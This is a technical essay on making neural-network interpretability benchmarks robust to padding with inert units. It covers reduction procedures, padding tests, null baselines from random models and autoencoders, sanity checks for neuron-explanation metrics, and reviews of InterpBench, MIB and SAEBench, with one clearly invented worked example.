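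The two mechanisms differ more when there are more inputs. Suppose a network has to decide whether an odd number of its ten binary inputs are 1. A counter and a table need very different explanations here. The counter can do the task with 10 hidden units, each of which switches on at a different total. The table needs 512, one for every combination with an odd number of 1s, and deleting any of them makes the network wrong on that combination.

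If a score were always the same for networks that compute the same function, an auditor could compute it from a list of inputs and outputs alone, so it would ignore structure. An effective score has the same defect if the auditor defines it as the score of the smallest network that computes the function, because the 512-unit table would then get the score of a much smaller network.

In one setting, the function of a reduced network determines its structure. If the domain includes all inputs, two irreducible networks with one layer of tanh units compute the same function only if they are identical except for the order and signs of their units. *Complete Identification* cites a similar result for deeper tanh networks. But the function doesn't determine the structure for ReLU networks, or for networks that only have to agree on a limited set of inputs, as in the XOR example.

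A structural score should only have to stay the same when someone adds, removes or merges inert parts according to a fixed list of rules. It may change when the working mechanism changes.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, similarly assume that an interpretation should still hold after changes to components outside the circuit that performs the task. They use this principle to test whether two models work the same way without explaining either. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether each variant's hidden values resemble those of its own parent more than those of the other model. They measure resemblance by how well a linear map converts one set of values into the other. Their score is near 1 if the variants are equally close to both models and near 0 if each variant is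 closer to its own parent.

The test was run on six hand-designed methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four methods sort the list and two count the numbers. Each method had 100 transformer implementations, all at least 96 percent accurate. Pairs of models that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01. The test therefore distinguished models by mechanism even though they mostly give the same answers.

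On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, Pythia and GPT-2 models scored 0.13 when compared with each other, and 0.73 and 0.92 when compared within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, the test depends on identifying the circuit correctly. Pruning can produce a circuit that wasn't in the original network, as in the earlier examples, while removing provably inert parts doesn't carry this risk.

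The narrower requirement has a difficulty of its own, because a network can combine two mechanisms. Let h1 and h2 be the units of the counter and t1 and t2 those of the table:

```
y = 0.5*h1 - h2 + 0.5*t1 + 0.5*t2
```

On the four XOR inputs, h1 − 2·h2 = t1 + t2, so one of the four units is redundant. If the auditor deletes t1 and adjusts the other weights to compensate, the outgoing weight of t2 becomes 0 and only the counter remains. If the auditor deletes h1 instead, the outgoing weight of h2 becomes 0 and only the table remains. Both reduced copies give the same outputs as the submission on the four inputs, but their n-cuts are 0.86 and 1.03.

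Neither deletion in this example is valid if the domain includes inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), where the counter outputs 1 and the table outputs 0. Otherwise, the auditor should choose the order of deletion in advance or report both scores.

Trained networks can contain far more overlap than this. In the small XOR network described at the start, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly. The units in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also trained networks with two hidden layers of k units each on single logic gates. The median number of explanations rose from 38 for k = 2 to 910,000 for k = 5, and no network had exactly one.

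Some of these explanations probably pass only because the test is lenient. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right label on inputs close to 0 and 1, and a stricter comparison of outputs over a wider domain would presumably eliminate many. Training a network on several gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The problem also occurs outside XOR, as the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

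Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. They also found that selecting for simplicity or sparsity still leaves more than one circuit. Having so many valid circuits is a serious problem for a structural score, because whoever submits a network could search them and report the one that scores best. The auditor should therefore score the whole reduced network, or a circuit selected by a procedure fixed in advance.

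## Building a benchmark that padding cannot move

If a benchmark ranks networks by their effective scores, padding should gain a submission nothing. That depends on the reduction, which can miss inert parts or delete working ones, so the organisers have to test their own procedure as well as the submissions. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the input domain, the tolerances, the scoring code and the list of reduction rules before accepting any submissions.
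2. Reduce the submission.
3. Verify that the reduced copy computes the same function.
4. Report the nominal and effective scores side by side.
5. Run the padding test: add random padding to the submission, reduce and score it again, and require the effective score to stay within the tolerance.
6. Compare the effective score with null baselines.
7. Ablate the scored parts and check that the network needs them.

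### An invented submission

The submission in this example and all its numbers are invented. The submission is a network that sorts inputs into five classes, with 20 inputs, a hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, 5 outputs, and a skip path that connects every input directly to every output. The benchmark scores the share of zeros among the weights into and out of the hidden layer. It mistakenly ignores the skip path.

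The organisers fix the domain as all inputs between 0 and 1. They allow the logits to differ by at most 0.001 and the score to move by at most half a percentage point. The reduction then finds the following:

| Hidden units | Number | Weights | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 40 | 1,000 | 600 |
| All-zero | 30 | 750 | 750 |
| Unread | 20 | 500 | 460 |
| Second copies of working units | 10 | 250 | 150 |
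| Total | 100 | 2,500 | 1,960 |

The submission and its reduced copy have the same skip path, so subtracting one network from the other cancels it. The result is a network with one hidden layer, and the polynomial-time test from the previous section proves that its output is zero everywhere on the domain. On 10,000 new inputs, the logits of the submission and its reduced copy differ by at most 0.000002, which is rounding error.

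The nominal score is 1,960/2,500, or 78.4 percent, and the effective score is 600/1,000, or 60.0 percent. The gap is no reason to reject the submission, because ordinary training can leave this many useless units.

For the padding test, a program makes 300 padded copies. For each copy, it randomly picks some of the eight edits, the number of units and the new weights, then applies the edits one after another so that they can combine.

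One copy scores 64.0 percent because the reduction failed to merge ten units whose incoming weights the program had split. The reduction merged only units with identical weights, and rounding had changed the last digit of some. Each of the ten extra units had 25 incoming weights, 20 of them zero, so together they added 250 weights and 200 zeros, bringing the score to 800/1,250, or 64 percent. This is a fault in the benchmark, not in the submission. The organisers allow a difference of one millionth when merging, make 300 new copies, and get 60.0 percent every time.

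By the 3/N rule, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such random paddings would now move the score. But someone who wants a better rank won't pad at random, so the organisers should also search for padding that moves the score, for example by repeatedly varying whichever copy has moved it most so far.

The null baselines are 19 ordinary networks without a skip path, which the organisers prune at random as far as they can while matching the submission's accuracy. The best baseline has an effective sparsity of 47 percent. The submission passes because it beats all 19, which would happen only one time in 20 if it were no different from the baselines.

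The submission fails the last step, so the organisers reject it. The network classifies 94 percent of test inputs correctly, where guessing would get 20 percent. The organisers had required that removing the scored part lower accuracy by at least half of the margin above guessing, which is 37 percentage points. Holding every hidden unit at its average lowers accuracy by only 3 points, to 91 percent. Holding the skip path at its average instead lowers it to 38 percent.

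The skip path also explains the easy win over the baselines, which had no skip path. A plain linear map with 100 weights, trained alone, reaches 92 percent. A sparsity score would rank it last because none of its weights is zero, but it is surely the easiest of these networks to understand.

A failed step doesn't always mean that the submission should go:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Nominal score far above the effective score | Publish both and rank by the effective score |
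| Reduced copy computes a different function | Repair the reduction before publishing a score |
| Padding moves the effective score | Repair the score or the reduction, then rescore every submission |
| Null baseline scores as well | Reject the claim that the score reflects something learned |
| Network works without the scored part | Reject the submission |

### Random models as baselines

Reduction can't help when working parts score well for uninteresting reasons. The usual null baseline for a modularity score is a copy of the network with shuffled weights. Joshi and colleagues use a random encoder as the baseline for a disentanglement score. For scores that rate descriptions of learned features, one can randomise the whole language model.

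In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on several randomised versions of it. One version had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and used each description to judge which marked words in a text activated the latent. The score was the AUROC, the chance of ranking a true case above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

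In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m.

The random models' latents are easy to describe because many respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Individual words are rare in text, and a random network seems to preserve this sparsity or even increase it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. A benchmark could report the spread alongside the interpretability score, although the spread is only a rough sign of abstraction.

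Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent writes. The researchers froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. They tested the autoencoders mainly on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents.

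These baselines score about as well as fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. A causal edit might transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speak French.

Those figures come from the soft-frozen version, which is a generous baseline because its decoder can still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

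The strictly frozen versions did worse on most measures. An ordinary autoencoder explained 85 percent of the variation in the model's activity and the soft-frozen version 79 percent, but completely freezing the decoder or the encoder reduced this to 58 or 60 percent. Editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Probing scores barely differed. With 225 latents active at a time, a frozen decoder matched the trained one at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance, so I would trust the probing score least. A benchmark should use the strictly frozen baselines and publish the margin over them.

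Dead latents don't explain these results. At most about 1 percent of latents were dead in any version, and the interpretability score excluded them.

### Sanity checks for neuron explanations

The formula that grades a description can also be flawed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 such formulas using two tests. Each test starts from the correct labels for a concept, which mark the inputs where it is present. The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong positive labels as there are correct ones, as if the description were too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both cases. A formula passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of neurons.

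Only five formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the share of real neurons whose scores dropped under some of the formulas.

| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
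| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Recall is the share of a neuron's strongest activations that fit the description. It ignores all other inputs, so a description such as "any text" gets a perfect score. Most of the other failures involve neurons that rarely activate. Suppose a neuron is active on one passage in a thousand, and a description fits those passages and an equal number on which the neuron is inactive. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive passages, falls only from 1 to 0.9995. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, because the neuron is inactive on half of the passages that fit the description.

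Both random-baseline studies graded descriptions with metrics that don't reliably penalise overly broad ones. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activate a latent and 50 that don't, which amounts to balanced accuracy, and Heap and colleagues used AUROC. Part of the similarity between trained and random features could therefore come from the grading. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparisons with F1 or correlation, though doing so would be useful and require few resources.

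Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues found, for instance, that cosine similarity depends heavily on a neuron's average activation, which has no bearing on whether the description is right.

### Three repairs to the score

A score that ignored inert structure by design would need no reduction. One approach is to weight each unit by its causal effect:

```
score = (sum over units of  effect * tidiness) / (sum over units of effect)
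```

Let tidiness be the share of a hidden unit's incoming weights that are zero, and let effect be the largest change in the output when the unit takes its value from another input. The score weights each unit's tidiness by its effect. In the XOR network, h1 and h2 each have an effect of 2 and a tidiness of 0, so the score is 0. Unread units, silent units and islands have no effect, so adding them does not change the score.

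The cancelling pair from the earlier sections still raises the score. Its two units each read only x1, so their tidiness is 0.5, and each has an effect of 5. This brings the score to 5/14, or 0.36, and outgoing weights of 500 and −500 would bring it to almost 0.5. An identity layer also raises the score, because its units carry the whole computation and have tidy incoming weights. One such layer gives a score of 0.25, and ten give 0.45.

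A benchmark can also penalize size by replacing the share of zeros with a total, such as the number of nonzero weights or the number of bits needed to write the network down. Padding then can't improve the score. It can still worsen it, which is unfair to a network whose inert parts come from training, but the network's owner can avoid the penalty by removing them. Subtracting a fixed penalty per unit from a sparsity score doesn't work. The first dead unit raises the XOR network's sparsity by 33 points, so the penalty would have to be at least that large, and an unpadded network with 100 units would start 3,300 points down.

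Size by itself is a poor measure of interpretability, since a small dense network can be hard to understand. DCI-ES sensibly reports it as a separate number. Size also needs to be measured on the whole submission, which in the invented example would have included the skip path.

### Quantities that ignore flat directions

A more ambitious repair counts only the parameters that matter. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss:

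```
loss    = average over inputs of (new output - original output)^2
V(e)    = volume of nearby weight settings with loss below e
lambda  = the power in V(e) ~ e^lambda as e goes to 0
effective parameter count = 2 * lambda
```

This loss compares the network with its own original outputs, so two networks don't count as equivalent just because they make the same number of mistakes. If a single weight w changes the loss by w², the loss is below e for all w between −√e and √e. The volume is then 2·e^0.5, so lambda is 0.5 and the weight counts as one parameter. A weight that can take any value without affecting the output counts as zero parameters, because lowering e doesn't restrict it.

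Rescaling doesn't change the count. A silent unit adds nothing to it, because all the unit's parameters are free. An identity layer also adds nothing, because small positive changes to its weights leave it linear, and the next layer's weights can compensate for them.

Unread units still raise the learning coefficient's parameter count. Suppose we add v·ReLU(x1 − 0.5) to the XOR network, with v = 0 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving v away from 0 produces a loss of v²/24, and no small change to the other weights can cancel it, so v counts as a parameter although the unit does nothing. The unit's two incoming weights and its bias can change without affecting the loss while v = 0, so the unit adds one parameter to the count instead of four. The learning coefficient depends on how small changes to the weights would affect the loss, and a small change to v would make the unit affect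 the output. Cancelling pairs can raise the count for the same reason.

The limit as e goes to 0 also makes the count sensitive to differences too small to matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose measuring lambda at a chosen noise level. Their example is a loss of c²w² + w⁴, with c much smaller than 1. The weight w counts as half a parameter at a coarse level, where only the w⁴ term matters, and as a whole one at a fine level. They leave open how to choose the level, so a benchmark would have to fix it in advance.

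They also propose new coordinates for each layer, called the interaction basis. It keeps only the directions in which the layer's activity varies over the data and a change would affect the output. Silent units fail the first condition, and unread units fail the second. The activity of a cancelling pair varies only in the direction where both units move together, and their effects on the output cancel there. If the activity includes a constant entry for the bias, constant units disappear too.

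Identity layers are the exception. An identity layer repeats the variables of an existing layer and connects each one only to its copy, so a score that averages sparsity over the layers would rise.

The next table shows the results of applying every repair to the XOR network. The entries for the learning coefficient show whether the edit can raise the coefficient in networks with one output. The island needs an identity layer first, so its row shows what the island adds to the effect of that layer.

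| Edit | Effect-weighted score, 0 before | Nonzero weights, 6 before | Learning coefficient | Interaction basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero unit | 0 | 6 | no change | no change |
| Unread unit | 0 | 7 | can rise | no change |
| Silent unit | 0 | 9 | no change | no change |
| Constant unit | 0 | 7 | can rise | no change |
| Duplicate of h2 | 0 | 9 | no change | no change |
| Cancelling pair | 0.36 | 10 | can rise | no change |
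| Identity layer | 0.25 | 8 | no change | extra layer |
| Island | 0.25, as before | 9, from 8 | can rise | no change |
| Rescaling of h2 | 0 | 6 | no change | no change |

The interaction basis does best here, but it can remove too much. The XOR network's output is h1 − 2·h2, so only that one direction in the hidden layer matters. The basis therefore hides the two units that explain how the network computes XOR. The basis has also worked mainly on small examples. Bushnaq and colleagues say that in a follow-up study, a variant found sparse, modular and interpretable structure in toy models but was much less useful on large language models.

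None of these repairs can replace reduction yet, so I would rank submissions by the effective score and publish the numbers of working units and nonzero weights beside it.

### What existing benchmarks already provide

An organiser can test a reduction on networks whose inert parts are known. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so the algorithm each network implements is known. But most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, which makes the inert parts far too easy to find.

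Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow the same programs. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers with known circuits. They gave the networks extra attention heads outside the circuit. During training, they replaced these heads' activations with their values on other inputs and penalised any change in the output. The finished networks therefore contain labelled inert parts with ordinary-looking weights.

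The parts outside the circuit are inert only in the weak sense. Gupta and colleagues point out that a head outside the circuit may still add a constant, and may do something else on inputs outside the task. When they replaced activations with averages, only the circuit's parts had an effect, but when they replaced them with zeros, other parts did too. A reduction that has to hold for all inputs could reasonably keep these heads. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on a language model.

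Other benchmarks fix the models and let entrants submit only an analysis, which removes most opportunities for padding. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. They have no known circuit for these, so they added a model in the style of InterpBench. Entrants submit circuits of different sizes, and the benchmark measures how faithfully each reproduces the full model's preference between two answers:

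```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) - m(empty)) / (m(model) - m(empty))
```

Here m is the difference between the two answers' logits, and the empty circuit has every part ablated. One of the two circuit scores is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from none of the model's edges to all of them. The other is the area between that curve and 1, and a lower value of this score is better.

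Both measure circuit size as a share of edges, so neither can fairly compare models with different amounts of inert structure. Suppose faithfulness rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 20 percent of the edges and then stays there. The area under the curve is 0.90. Adding nine inert edges for every existing one would fit the same circuits into the first 2 percent and raise the area to 0.99. The scale also gives little weight to circuits that a person could read. Circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges account for only 1 percent of the range, while those with more than half account for 50 percent.

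MIB also has a track in which entrants submit a method for splitting a layer's activity into features, and the benchmark intervenes on those features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better there than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. As described earlier, interventions can succeed through dormant pathways, and a more flexible method probably has more ways to find one. Organisers of such a track could check for this by adding silent units to a copy of the model and seeing whether a submission's score rises.

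*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) rates more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the benchmark relies on labelled concepts, such as a person's profession, and on the model's behaviour. Two of the measures remove latents and use a separate probe to check whether a concept disappears, but they don't run the language model. A latent could therefore get credit for information that the model never uses. Other measures, including the causal edits described above, do run the model.

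Synthetic data can supply the missing ground truth. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. One common type of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variation but recovered only 3 of the features, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right ones. Another type recovered 99.9 percent of the features, but only 43 percent when some were much rarer than others, as in real models.

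### Would anyone pad a network?

Protecting against padding is useful even if nobody pads networks on purpose, because training on a structural score can have the same result. Changing a working weight usually harms performance on the task, whereas changing an inert one doesn't, so even a small reward for structure can move the inert weights.

Unread units can raise the modularity score C from an earlier section if their incoming weights come from their own clusters. Suppose C is 0.6 and the total squared weight is 1. Suppose also that training maximizes an objective that adds C and subtracts 0.01 times the total squared weight, a common penalty for keeping weights small. Growing the unread units' incoming weights then improves the objective until their squares sum to about 5.3. This raises C to 0.94 without changing the working weights.

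Researchers have seen training exploit scores in related ways. Filan and colleagues had to block rescaling when they trained for a low n-cut. SAEBench measures feature absorption, a distortion that sparsity training causes in autoencoders. A latent for words starting with S may fail to activate on an arbitrary 5 percent of them, because other latents already cover those words and leaving it off makes the code sparser. These latents aren't inert, but they show that optimising a structural score can make features harder to understand.

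### When the model is too large to reduce

Nobody can yet fully reduce a large language model, because the proofs cover only small networks. But the padding test takes little compute, and it can show that a score is unreliable even without a full reduction.

Partial reduction is also worthwhile, since searching for disconnected units and merging exact copies takes little time even in large layers. The auditor should then list the rules used and describe the result as the score after applying them, because it could still be too high or too low.

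The auditor can estimate how much inert structure is left by sampling units. If the auditor ablates 300 randomly chosen units and 90 have no measurable effect, about 30 percent of all units are probably inert on the test data, give or take 5 points. This estimate misses duplicates and cancelling pairs. But if removing 30 percent of the units from two models would change their ranking, the auditor already knows not to rely on that ranking.

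Null baselines take more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Each autoencoder in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so training both strictly frozen versions would add about a day. Ablating the scored part as a whole takes only a few runs over the test data, and this check led to the rejection in the invented example.
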